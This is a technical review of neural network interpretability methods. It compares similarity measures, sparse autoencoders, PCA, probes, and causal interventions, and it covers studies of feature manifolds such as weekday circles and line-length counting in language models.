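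The results on real image classifiers were mixed. Matching SAE features instead of neurons raised the score at both tested layers of a vision transformer. In ResNet50, it raised the score at a deep layer but lowered it at an intermediate one. Linear regression generally predicted one network's neurons better from the other network's SAE features than from its neurons. Predicting SAE features from SAE features, however, gave worse scores than using neurons alone in both classifiers, possibly because the reconstruction errors of two SAEs add up.

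SAE features improved predictions of activity in one person's brain scans by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer, and three other people showed similar patterns. Nobody knows the true features of these classifiers, so Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs may be building new representations rather than undoing superposition. They tested only matching and regression, leaving RSA to future work.

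### Outliers and large variances

A few activations can control a similarity score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a set of activations with a copy in which they had moved some of the points a long way in one direction. They proved that as the distance grows, linear CKA approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/v × √d

Here ρ is the share of points that stay in place, m is their mean, v is the average squared length of the original activations, and d is the effective dimension of those activations. We measure m, v and d from the overall mean.

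In one test, 10,000 points were drawn from each of two separate cubes in 1,000 dimensions, and one cube was then moved away from the other. The points within each cube kept the same arrangement, and the cubes remained easy to tell apart, but CKA between the original and shifted data fell below 0.2. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11 for this case.

They then took activations from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and moved the activations for one class without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to nearly zero, although a single linear classifier could still sort both the original and the moved activations with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations for one image out of 10,000 had the same effect, but they had to be moved much farther.

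Davari and colleagues made these shifts by hand, so they also tested whether training could produce such scores. They trained the CIFAR-10 network further to change the CKA between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. Its accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after they made all the layers look similar, and 85.4% after they made them look different. They could also make the chart of CKA scores resemble a Christmas tree or a goblin. In the network whose layers looked similar, training had moved the activations for a group of images from one class away from the rest, much as in the handmade examples.

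CKA can also overstate similarity. The early layers of a trained network had high CKA with those of an untrained network and those of a network trained on random labels, although the networks' image filters looked very different. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures together, but they don't reject CKA, since the problematic shifts may never occur in many applications.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. At each step, they tested whether a classifier could read information about the monkey's task from the artificial data. In one experiment, the monkeys had to attend to either colour or motion. Even when the CKA similarity was close to 1, the classifier was less accurate at identifying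 which one the monkey had to attend to from the artificial data than from the real recordings.

They also found no general threshold for a good score. For one set of recordings, the score at which the artificial data contained most of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. CKA reached high values early because it depends mainly on the components with the most variance.

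A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose network A represents two uncorrelated features, f with variance 10 and g with variance 1, along perpendicular directions. Network B represents only f, and network C represents only g. The scores are

CKA(A, B) = 10/√(10² + 1²) = 0.995

CKA(A, C) = 1/√(10² + 1²) = 0.10

Someone who saw only the score of 0.995 could conclude that A and B represent the same things, even though B lacks one of A's two features.

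### Equal importance, unequal variance

A tenfold difference in variance would matter less if the feature with more variance were also more important to the network. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training networks on features that were equally important by design. In their simplest experiment, a small network received 32 binary inputs and learned to give two answers perfectly on new data. The easy answer was the value of one input, and the hard answer was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd.

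*Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%. The top two principal components split the activations into two clusters according to the easy feature, with almost no sign of the hard one. A researcher who plotted these components would think the network was doing something much simpler than it was.

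The hard feature still had a causal role. Lampinen and colleagues computed a difference vector for each feature. Adding this vector to the activations or subtracting it could reverse the network's answer for that feature without affecting its answer for the other, unless the change was extremely large. The hard feature needed a much smaller change because its two values were closer together in the activations.

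Representational similarity analysis (RSA) also gave misleading results. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained only on the hard feature did not look particularly similar to one another, though they all computed the same thing.

Learning order explains part of the gap, because networks usually learn easy features first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest is largely because a network can compute a hard feature from different intermediate results, which spreads the variance over more dimensions. When the researchers counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs as part of the hard feature, and trained on that feature first, the gap disappeared.

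Other properties unrelated to importance also changed how much of the variance a feature accounted for. Features present in 10% of the training examples accounted for less than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In transformers that gave several answers in sequence, features reported earlier usually accounted for more. The bias didn't always favour easier features. In one experiment, image networks with residual connections represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Small networks trained with Adam and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, slightly favoured the hard feature.

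Linear probes can avoid the problem in principle, because the inverse covariance in w ∝ S⁻¹δ compensates for a feature's scale. If we shrink a feature and its noise by the same factor, the best probe separates the classes just as well. But noise that doesn't shrink with the feature hides weak features more than strong ones. Regularisation, such as the term rI that Sadeghi and Becker add, also reduces the weight on directions with little variance. And a probe finds only the concepts that a researcher has thought to label.

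### Do SAEs share the bias?

SAEs use sparsity to find directions that the covariance cannot determine, but their training loss still depends on variance. The reconstruction error is a sum of squares, so leaving out a feature with ten times the variance adds ten times as much error. The L1 penalty also removes weak activations. With λ at 0.2, it reduces the measured strength of a feature that has its own atom by 0.1, so the SAE that minimizes this loss sets the atom's activation to zero whenever the feature's strength is below 0.1, however much the network's output depends on the feature.

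Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found an extreme case in some language models, where a few enormous activation values can put up to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component. One SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that component. The total figure hid this error because the variance outside the first component made up only about 0.12% of the total.

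The large component also made the dictionaries less stable. Each training run rebuilt it from different atoms, which then ranked as the most important. On average, 47 of the 50 most important atoms had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 atoms chosen at random. When Delisle and Tan removed the first component before training and added it back to the reconstruction, the share of the top 50 atoms that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Some of the disagreement between SAEs may therefore come from the distribution of variance rather than from a lack of stable features.

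Large variances can also keep other atoms from being used at all. A TopK SAE selects a fixed number of atoms for each input, and it tends to select those aligned with high-variance directions. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that in Evo1, a language model for DNA, 71% of the atoms were dead, meaning never selected, even after the mean was subtracted. Before selection, the median variance of the live atoms' readings was 2.9 times that of the dead atoms' readings.

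Sparsity also biases SAEs towards concepts that fit in a few dimensions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) considers step-by-step reasoning text, which often contains a simple cue, such as the word "wait", but whose other distinguishing properties vary over many dimensions. The paper proves that the part of this variation an idealised L1 method recovers shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. An SAE could therefore return a clear feature for "wait" that seems to represent reasoning.

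### Confounded means and control tasks

When a difference of means mixes a concept with something unrelated, such as the length of the text, the unrelated part can dominate. Suppose the concept shifts activations by a vector s, and length shifts them by t. If 80% of the examples with the concept are long, compared with 30% of those without it, then

δ = s + (0.8 − 0.3)t = s + ½t

Suppose s and t are perpendicular, and t is √10 times as long as s, which corresponds to a tenfold difference in variance between equally common features. The angle between δ and the concept's own direction is then about 58 degrees, so δ is closer to the direction for length. Collecting more examples with the same imbalance doesn't help, because it only measures the same mixture more precisely. Training a probe on the unbalanced data doesn't solve the problem either, since length helps predict the labels. Balancing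 the classes so that the same share of each is long removes the second term.

Even without a confound, high probe accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned from its training labels. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to check for this. For a probe that reads parts of speech, the researcher gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a second probe of the same kind can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. Suppose the first probe scores 95% and the second scores 90%. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is five points, which suggests that memorising words could account for much of the first probe's accuracy. If the second probe scored only 60%, the same 95% would be much better evidence that the activations encode parts of speech in an easily readable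 form.

An untrained network provides another control. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, a linear classifier read the easy feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy before any training, because the random weights carried the input value forward. A similar score after training would therefore not show that the network had learned to represent the feature.

Neither control detects a confound like text length. Random labels are unrelated to length, so a probe that relies on length could still have high selectivity. Researchers can instead test the probe on examples where the concept and the confound don't occur together, such as short texts with the concept and long texts without it. Marks and Tegmark's two sets of statements, about larger and smaller numbers, served this purpose.

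## Which description better captures what the network computes?

A probe can pass every control and still read something the network never uses. To find out what the network does use, researchers have to compare a description with the network's own behaviour. They do this in three ways, from the weakest test to the strongest:

- **Reconstruction:** rebuild each activation from its description and measure how much of the variance is lost.
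- **Substitution:** put the rebuilt activation back into the network and measure how much the output changes.
- **Isolated intervention:** use the description to change one variable, such as the country a city is in, and check that answers about other variables stay the same.

A description that copied the activation would score perfectly on reconstruction and substitution but explain nothing. Only isolated intervention requires a description to separate the activation into distinct parts.

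### Why PCA's record at reconstruction proves little

For a given number of dimensions k, no subspace rebuilds activations better than the top k principal components. The variance that a subspace keeps is

λ₁c₁ + λ₂c₂ + … + λₙcₙ

where λⱼ is the variance along the jth component and cⱼ is the squared length of the part of that component's direction that lies inside the subspace. Each cⱼ is between 0 and 1, and together they add up to k. The sum is therefore largest when the k components with the most variance each have a cⱼ of 1, which is the subspace that PCA chooses.

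The proof uses only variances, but Lampinen and colleagues found that a network can rely on a feature that accounts for little of the variance.

The guarantee also covers only methods that use the same k directions for every activation. An SAE can choose different atoms for each one. For the triangle of three features, one principal component loses half the variance, while one atom per activation loses none. However, comparing the number of active atoms with the number of components makes the SAE's description look shorter than it is, because that description must also record which atoms are active. Identifying one atom out of 16,384 takes 14 bits.

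### What SAEs leave out

Some of an SAE's reconstruction error can be predicted from the activation, so the error may matter more than random noise would. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a linear map from the activation to the error on 150,000 activations, using public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. On 97,000 other activations, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was even easier to predict, and larger SAEs mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

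Engels and colleagues conclude that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. Shrinkage can't be the whole explanation, because it would make the predicted error parallel to the activation, but the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

They called the part of the error that the map could not predict the nonlinear error. In the middle layers, larger dictionaries with the same number of active atoms reduced the linear part but left the nonlinear part about the same size. Computing the atoms' strengths with a better method than the one-pass encoder reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% and hardly changed the nonlinear part. If these trends continue, larger dictionaries alone will never remove the nonlinear error, although that is an extrapolation.

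The nonlinear error also matters in the substitution test. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction in Gemma 2 9B, the model regained predictive accuracy roughly in proportion to the size of that part. So the model is sensitive to what the SAE leaves out. This doesn't show that the model uses it, because unusual activations can disrupt a network whatever they contain. Earlier work had found that SAE errors did more damage than random changes of the same size, but the gap disappeared when researchers took the comparison changes from differences between real activations.

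### Signals that are nearly always on

Some atoms in a sparse dictionary are active on 10–50% of tokens. These dense atoms reflect a signal in the activations, not a fault in the training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, removed the subspace spanned by the dense atoms from the activations of a late layer of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense atoms. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparser atoms did not have this effect.

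However, the way the SAE represents the signal depends on the method. Dense atoms tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A quantity that can be positive or negative needs only one direction, but an SAE's strengths can't be negative, so it uses one atom for each sign. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives that the best SAE for a single variable uses one atom if the variable is sparse and two opposite atoms if it is dense. The pairs disappear when the SAE allows negative strengths. Counting each atom as a feature of the network would therefore count a variable represented by a pair twice.

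Sun and colleagues identified functions for several of the dense signals. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph, which is information a model needs constantly. Another pair correlates strongly with the model's uncertainty about the next token. Removing the pair's direction reduced that uncertainty, and the effect shrank when they froze the normalisation step through which the signal appeared to act.

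Other pairs don't have a fixed meaning. In one passage, the two atoms of a pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model along the pairs that worked best and asked a language model which atom's examples each continuation resembled. The judgements were "unclear" 2–5% of the time when the examples came from the same passage, compared with 53–80% when they came from other passages. A direction like this may represent whatever the current topic is, and a dictionary that gives each atom one permanent label can't describe it correctly.

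Dense signals, which vary on nearly every token, are hard to describe with a sparse list of features but easy to describe with aggregate statistics, because they contribute to the covariance on nearly every token. One class of dense atoms lies almost entirely within the first few principal components, so the discrete description of these atoms largely repeats the aggregate one.

### A task with known variables

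Researchers can test a dictionary more strictly when they already know which variables the network uses. In 2022, Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The model detects which name is repeated and where it appears, then suppresses that name so that it copies the other one. The three variables that matter are therefore the answer (Mary), the repeated name (John) and the order in which the names first appear.

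Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a supervised dictionary from these variables. The vector for "the answer is Mary" is the mean activation on prompts with that answer minus the mean over all prompts. They computed the other vectors the same way and rebuilt an activation as

â = μ + u(answer) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

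where μ is the overall mean. The result is a discrete description, with three items per activation, but every item in it is a difference of means. Comparing it with an SAE tests whether sparsity can find without labels what simple averages find with them.

Makelov and colleagues subtracted the vector for Mary and added the one for Alex to change the answer from Mary to Alex. They counted the edit as accurate if the model then predicted the same next token as it did with the real activation from a prompt with Alex in place of Mary. For the SAEs, they allowed a change of two atoms and chose the ones that brought the edited activation closest to the real one.

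They also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. An SAE with one atom for every combination of names and order could pass the accuracy test without separating the variables, because an edit could swap the only active atom.

Ordinary SAEs with an L1 penalty, trained on sentences from this task, preserved the model's behaviour well in the substitution test but were much worse than the supervised vectors at editing. TopK SAEs were almost as good as the supervised vectors at editing, but their setup gave them a considerable advantage because they too were trained only on this task, with three active atoms to match the three variables. Ordinary SAEs trained on general web text did worse at both substitution and editing.

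A second task used a small model and TopK SAEs, both trained on the same children's stories. Each prompt named an animal and a sport that a child loved, and ended "really loved both". After an edit using the supervised vectors, the model ranked the new animal above the other animals 73% of the time, compared with 77% when given the real activation. Changing two to eight SAE atoms had less effect than the supervised vectors. SAEs can therefore come close to a faithful set of variables under favourable conditions, but a researcher exploring an unfamiliar model won't usually have those conditions.

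The experiments also show a variance bias in a language model, similar to the one Lampinen and colleagues found in small networks. One attention head uses both the answer and the repeated name, and removing either has about the same effect on the output. But the vectors for the answers are slightly longer. With the best settings, the SAEs had an atom that matched reasonably well for 85% of the answers and only 10% of the repeated names. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the answers' contribution to the activations, the SAEs had matching atoms for more of the repeated names.

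### Swapping one variable at a time

RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the isolated-intervention test to facts about cities. The researcher replaces part of the activation for one city with the corresponding part from a prompt about another, and only the answer about the chosen attribute should change. The Paris-to-Tokyo editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used on frozen SAEs comes from RAVEL.

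*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes RAVEL in a wider benchmark, where half the prompts ask about the attribute the researcher is trying to change and half ask about another attribute. Leaving the activation unchanged therefore gives the right answer about half the time, as does a swap that changes every attribute.

MIB also has a multiple-choice task with questions such as what colour a brown box is. The variable to change is the position of the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is the fourth option, labelled D, in the original prompt and the second option, labelled K, in another. If a swap transfers only the position, the model should choose the letter of the second option in the original prompt. If it answers K, the swap has transferred the answer itself.

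The benchmark compares several ways of choosing what to swap. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) learns from labelled examples which individual coordinates to swap. For PCA and SAEs, the same kind of mask selects components or atoms. Distributed alignment search (DAS) doesn't select from ready-made units. It learns a subspace, and the swap is

a′ = a + P(b − a)

where b is the activation from the other prompt and P projects onto the subspace. Training rotates the subspace until the swaps produce the intended answers. All four methods thus use labels, but only DAS uses them to shape the units.

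The table gives percentages of correct outcomes. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) reproduce the scores for the four methods in *From Directions to Regions*, and these scores closely match the best-layer results of Mueller and colleagues. The last column gives Mueller and colleagues' best-layer scores for swapping the whole activation.

| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | DBM | DAS | Whole activation |
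|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 | 62 |
| Gemma-2, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 58.0 | 69.7 | 56 |
| Gemma-2, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 65.0 | 67.7 | 57 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 82.1 | 92.0 | 77 |
| Llama-3.1, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 | 62 |
| Llama-3.1, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 63.1 | 69.1 | 57 |
| Llama-3.1, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 60.4 | 64.1 | 53 |
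| Llama-3.1, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 75.0 | 91.7 | 68 |

On the city attributes, PCA and SAEs are never more than four points apart, and neither is consistently ahead. For language and country, both are also within five points of swapping the whole activation, so neither does much to isolate those attributes. Continent is the only attribute they clearly isolate.

On multiple choice, PCA beats SAEs by 13 points in Gemma and 9 in Llama. The SAEs also do worse than swapping the entire activation, possibly because swapping SAE features can't transfer information the SAE failed to capture. But PCA's lead depends on using the best layer. Averaged over layers, PCA scores 52 and SAEs score 51 in Gemma, while in Llama PCA scores 53 and SAEs score 58.

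Mueller and colleagues suspect that having only about 100 training examples hurt PCA. Their results on school science questions support this. That task also has an answer-position variable, but it has over 2,000 training examples. PCA led on the layer averages there, by 64 to 54 in Gemma and 72 to 55 in Llama. PCA therefore probably does have an advantage on answer position when there is enough data to estimate the components.

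In six of the eight rows, a mask over plain coordinates beats both PCA and SAEs. Mueller and colleagues conclude that neither PCA nor SAEs generally give better units than plain coordinates. This seriously weakens the claim that SAE atoms are the network's own variables, at least for the variables in this benchmark.

DAS performs best in every comparison, but this doesn't show that aggregate statistics are the better description. Its subspace has no preferred axes, like the subspaces in a distributed description, but DAS selects that subspace by how interventions affect the model's output, not by a mean or covariance. The results suggest that these variables occupy subspaces that neither high variance nor sparsity reliably identifies.

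Newer methods have raised the scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes two extensions of DAS that add nonlinear functions. In Llama-3.1, both reached 89% on continent and 79% on language in the best layer, compared with 83% and 70% for DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that a very flexible method can produce the right outcomes by learning the variable itself, even if the model doesn't represent it. The simpler extension did about as well as the more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring, but Arad and colleagues still call for more controls. A method by Shafran and colleagues that combines regions with local statistics also beat PCA and SAEs on all the city attributes.

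### Connecting features into a causal account

Benchmarks like MIB test one variable at a time, but a computation has multiple steps. The case for discrete features is strongest in describing these steps, because researchers can trace how one active feature contributes to the next.

Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs for this purpose in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained a relative of the SAE, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. For a single prompt, the researchers held the attention patterns and normalisation fixed. This made each feature's effect on the input to a later feature linear, so they could calculate it directly from the weights and draw it as an arrow.

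For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph has a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with features for California made the model answer "Sacramento". This experiment tests an intermediate step, Texas, that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

The same arrows could be drawn between principal components, but there would be far more of them. In a model with 768 dimensions, nearly every component has a nonzero value for every activation, so two layers have 768 × 768 = 589,824 possible connections at a single position. With 40 active features in each layer, there are 1,600. Makelov and colleagues found a similar advantage with their supervised dictionary. When they split attention scores into interactions between features, many were close to zero, and the few large ones were those that the known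 mechanism predicts.

Attribution graphs still leave much of the model's behaviour unexplained. When the transcoder's features replaced the MLPs entirely, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add error terms that make up the difference exactly, but nobody knows what those terms represent. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model attended to one token and not another. The researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Those successes are good evidence that some computations have discrete steps, but they can't show that the rest do.

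### The computation is also in the weights

Both kinds of description start from activations, and different computations can produce the same activations. Suppose a layer has two coordinates that always have the same value f, because the two properties they represent always occur together in the data. Three networks use this layer differently:

- Network A outputs the first coordinate.
- Network B outputs the second coordinate.
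- Network C outputs the average of the two.

All three have the same activations and give the same output, f, on every input. The mean, the covariance and any dictionary learned from the activations are therefore the same too. PCA finds one component, along (1, 1)/√2, and nothing in an SAE's training objective favors splitting that direction into two atoms. Intervening along it changes the three outputs by the same amount, so even a successful intervention wouldn't reveal the difference. Setting only the first coordinate to zero would reveal it, since the outputs become 0, f and ½f, but nothing in either description would lead a researcher to try this.

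Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues pressed this objection in 2025, arguing that some of the structure in activations comes from the data, so a method that uses only activations may describe patterns in the data that the network doesn't use as units. They proposed instead decomposing the weights into simple components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. In the example, the weights that read the layer are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), which immediately distinguishes the networks.

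The objection applies less strongly to attribution graphs, because the network's weights determine the arrows between features. But the features themselves are still learned from activations and could be the wrong units to connect. Decomposing the weights might avoid this problem, but Bushnaq and colleagues demonstrated their 2025 method only on toy models, so it could not yet replace either description for a large language model.

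## What happens when a concept varies continuously?

A city's continent and the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question each take one of a few separate values. Other concepts, such as a year, a colour or the number of characters already on a line of text, vary gradually. The days of the week form a cycle. The activations for a gradual or cyclic concept often lie along a curved shape with few dimensions, called a manifold.

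A single direction describes a manifold poorly. If the seven days of the week lie evenly around a circle, measuring along Monday's direction gives the same value for Tuesday as for Sunday. The mean and covariance also describe the circle poorly, because they can be the same for a triangle or a round cloud.

### The cost of tiling a circle

An SAE can cover a manifold with several atoms, each active on one stretch of it. Researchers call this tiling. Suppose activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and n evenly spaced atoms point to places on it. If only one atom can be active, the nearest one gives the best reconstruction. For an activation at an angle θ from that atom, the best strength is cos θ, which leaves a squared error of sin² θ. The angle is equally likely to be anywhere between −π/n and π/n, so the mean squared error is

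½ − n sin(2π/n)/(4π)

This gives 0.293 for 3 atoms, 0.087 for 6 and 0.023 for 12. The circle's total variance is 1, so these are also the fractions of the variance that the description loses. Doubling the number of atoms cuts the error to roughly a quarter, but no finite number of atoms removes it, whereas two ordinary coordinates describe every point exactly.

With two neighbouring atoms active at once, an SAE could also reconstruct every point exactly. Four atoms would be enough, one at each end of two perpendicular axes. The L1 penalty is still lower with more atoms, because the average sum of the two strengths, (n/π) tan(π/n) for n atoms, falls from 1.27 with 4 atoms to 1.05 with 8 and 1.01 with 24. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that finer tiling lowered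 the loss slightly. The improvement stopped only after the SAEs had used dozens of atoms on the circle.

Training can therefore produce two dozen atoms for a concept that needs only one number, an angle. A list of the active atoms doesn't show that they belong to a circle or which of them are neighbours.

### Features with more than one dimension

Bricken and colleagues had already speculated about feature manifolds in 2023. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, turned the idea into a definition and a method of search. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into simpler features, in either of two ways:

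- **Independent parts.** Latitude and longitude, for example, might vary independently of each other.
- **A mixture.** The feature consists of cases that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. Breeds of dog are an example, if each breed has its own direction.

A circle is irreducible. Its two coordinates are not independent, however the axes are rotated. On a unit circle, for example, if the horizontal coordinate is 0.8, the vertical one must be 0.6 or −0.6. A circle is also not a mixture, because no straight line contains more than two of its points.

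Engels and colleagues revised the superposition hypothesis to allow multidimensional features. In their version, an activation is a sum of a few irreducible features, each in its own small subspace, and the subspaces are nearly perpendicular to one another. The description is still a list of discrete features, but each entry can have several numbers instead of a single strength.

SAEs tile a continuous feature with atoms, and neighbouring atoms have similar directions. Engels et al. therefore grouped atoms by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the shapes. In GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order, and in Mistral 7B they found circles for days and months. They also report, from intervention experiments, that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to add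 days and months, such as when working out which day comes two days after Monday.

### A ring or seven points?

Moving around the circle does not necessarily change the concept gradually. Engels and colleagues found that mentioning an early time of day shifts a weekday's activation towards the day before, and a late time shifts it towards the day after, so the gaps between the days might represent times. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that the days behave more like seven separate states arranged in a circle.

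Researchers fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days of the week. They then moved activations around the ring in equal steps at layer 2 of 32, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." The output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. Steering at layer 28, close to the output, gave a smoother response.

Times of day shifted activations around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. In sentences about when a train leaves, steering along the ring had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. Gupta and colleagues also took the difference between late and early times and steered equally far along the part of it outside the ring. This changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model represents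 the time of day, but mostly outside the ring. In 32,799 excerpts of web text, the activations formed seven clusters with empty space between them.

The days of the week still lie in calendar order, and that order would be lost in a list of seven unrelated atoms. But seven isolated points would count as a mixture under Engels and colleagues' definition, because a line can pass through two of them and miss the other five. A smooth curve drawn through a few averages is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the values in between.

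### Counting the characters on a line

The most detailed study of a manifold is about text with a fixed line width. To predict a line break, a language model needs the number of characters in the current line, the line width and the length of the next word. Its input is a series of tokens, without character counts. In one test prompt, the current line has 42 characters, the limit is 50, and the next word is "aluminum". The word doesn't fit, so the model should predict a line break first.

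In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in wrapped text. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability.

Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that respond to the character count in a dictionary of 10 million. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges get wider as the count rises. They compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place.

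They then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six principal components capture 95% of their variance. Reconstructions from the ten features follow the curve closely, with slight kinks near the atoms. At most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths give the position between them.

The model stores the count along a curve that bends through six dimensions, which keeps nearby counts distinguishable while all the vectors stay about the same length. On a straight line, 150 counts would either be too close together to tell apart or stretch over an enormous range of lengths, and giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. A linear probe had explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, so a researcher who relied on the probe alone might have assumed that the model stores the count along one direction.

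To test the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed its subspace from an early layer. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also changed the count in the "aluminum" prompt from 42 to other values c, using the averages:

a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to control whether the model broke the line. The researchers used discrete features to identify what to average, then used the averages and principal components to construct the intervention.

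### How the model uses the curve

The model uses a few attention heads to compare the count with the line width. A head takes the dot product of a vector from the current position and a vector from an earlier position. A larger dot product makes the head draw more information from the earlier position. Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose weights rotate, or "twist", the curve for the count relative to the curve for the line width.

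We can see why this works on a circle, with the count i at angle iω and the line width k at angle kω. If a head rotates the counts forward by five steps, the dot product is cos((k − i − 5)ω), which is highest when five characters remain. The same rotation works for every line width, as long as the counts don't go all the way round the circle. With one-dimensional codes, the head could only multiply i by k, and that product has no peak near the end of the line.

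In the model, the vectors for equal counts and widths were only weakly aligned before the head's transformation, with a cosine of about 0.25. After the transformation, the cosine was close to 1 for counts slightly below the width. Several heads use different offsets. One of them gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the heads' summed outputs distinguish the two.

In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from averages. On real text, it scored a place with a line break higher than a place without one 91% of the time.

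The account also led to a prediction about new inputs. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, but in records of code changes they attend to "@@". When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length, the model stopped predicting the break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the disruptive ones tended to draw the heads' attention away from the line break. The researchers had not used these inputs to build their account, so the result is stronger evidence for it than a good reconstruction would be.

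### When is geometry simpler than features?

Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. They made little progress when they first tried to understand the task with only probes and interventions. Their probes measured a mixture of the current position and the line width, and they didn't expect the model to represent the width only at line breaks. They learned from the features which quantities to look for. But dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks until they tested them on text with known counts.

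Once the researchers knew the variables, geometry gave the simpler explanation, because one rotation replaces a large table of interactions between count features and width features. They call the extra detail in the discrete account a "complexity tax". However, constructing the curve took a lot of time and required a variable they could measure for every token. For steps that depend on meaning, such as predicting the word "aluminum", they relied on features alone. They also left parts of the task unexplained, including how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

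### Other models and other counts

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the work on openly available models. Accuracy at predicting line breaks depended on more than model size. Pythia-410m got 64% right, while the much larger GPT-2 XL got 20%. The best Gemma 2 model got 78%.

Models that did well usually represented the count along a smooth curve. SAEs for Llama and Gemma contained features whose activation rose and fell around a particular count, with peaks across the whole range. Automatic labels often failed to identify what these features responded to. The geometry differed from Claude's in two ways. Probes worked best between layers 3 and 18, never in the first two layers. Three principal components explained 94–98% of the variance among the averages in every model but GPT-2, whereas six explained 95% in Claude.

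Some of these differences may come from the experimental design. T-Tech wrapped every document at 150 characters, so the number of characters remaining was always 150 minus the count. A probe for one therefore also predicts the other, though a model may compute them in different layers. The evidence is also correlational, because it comes from probes and principal components without interventions on the models' behaviour.

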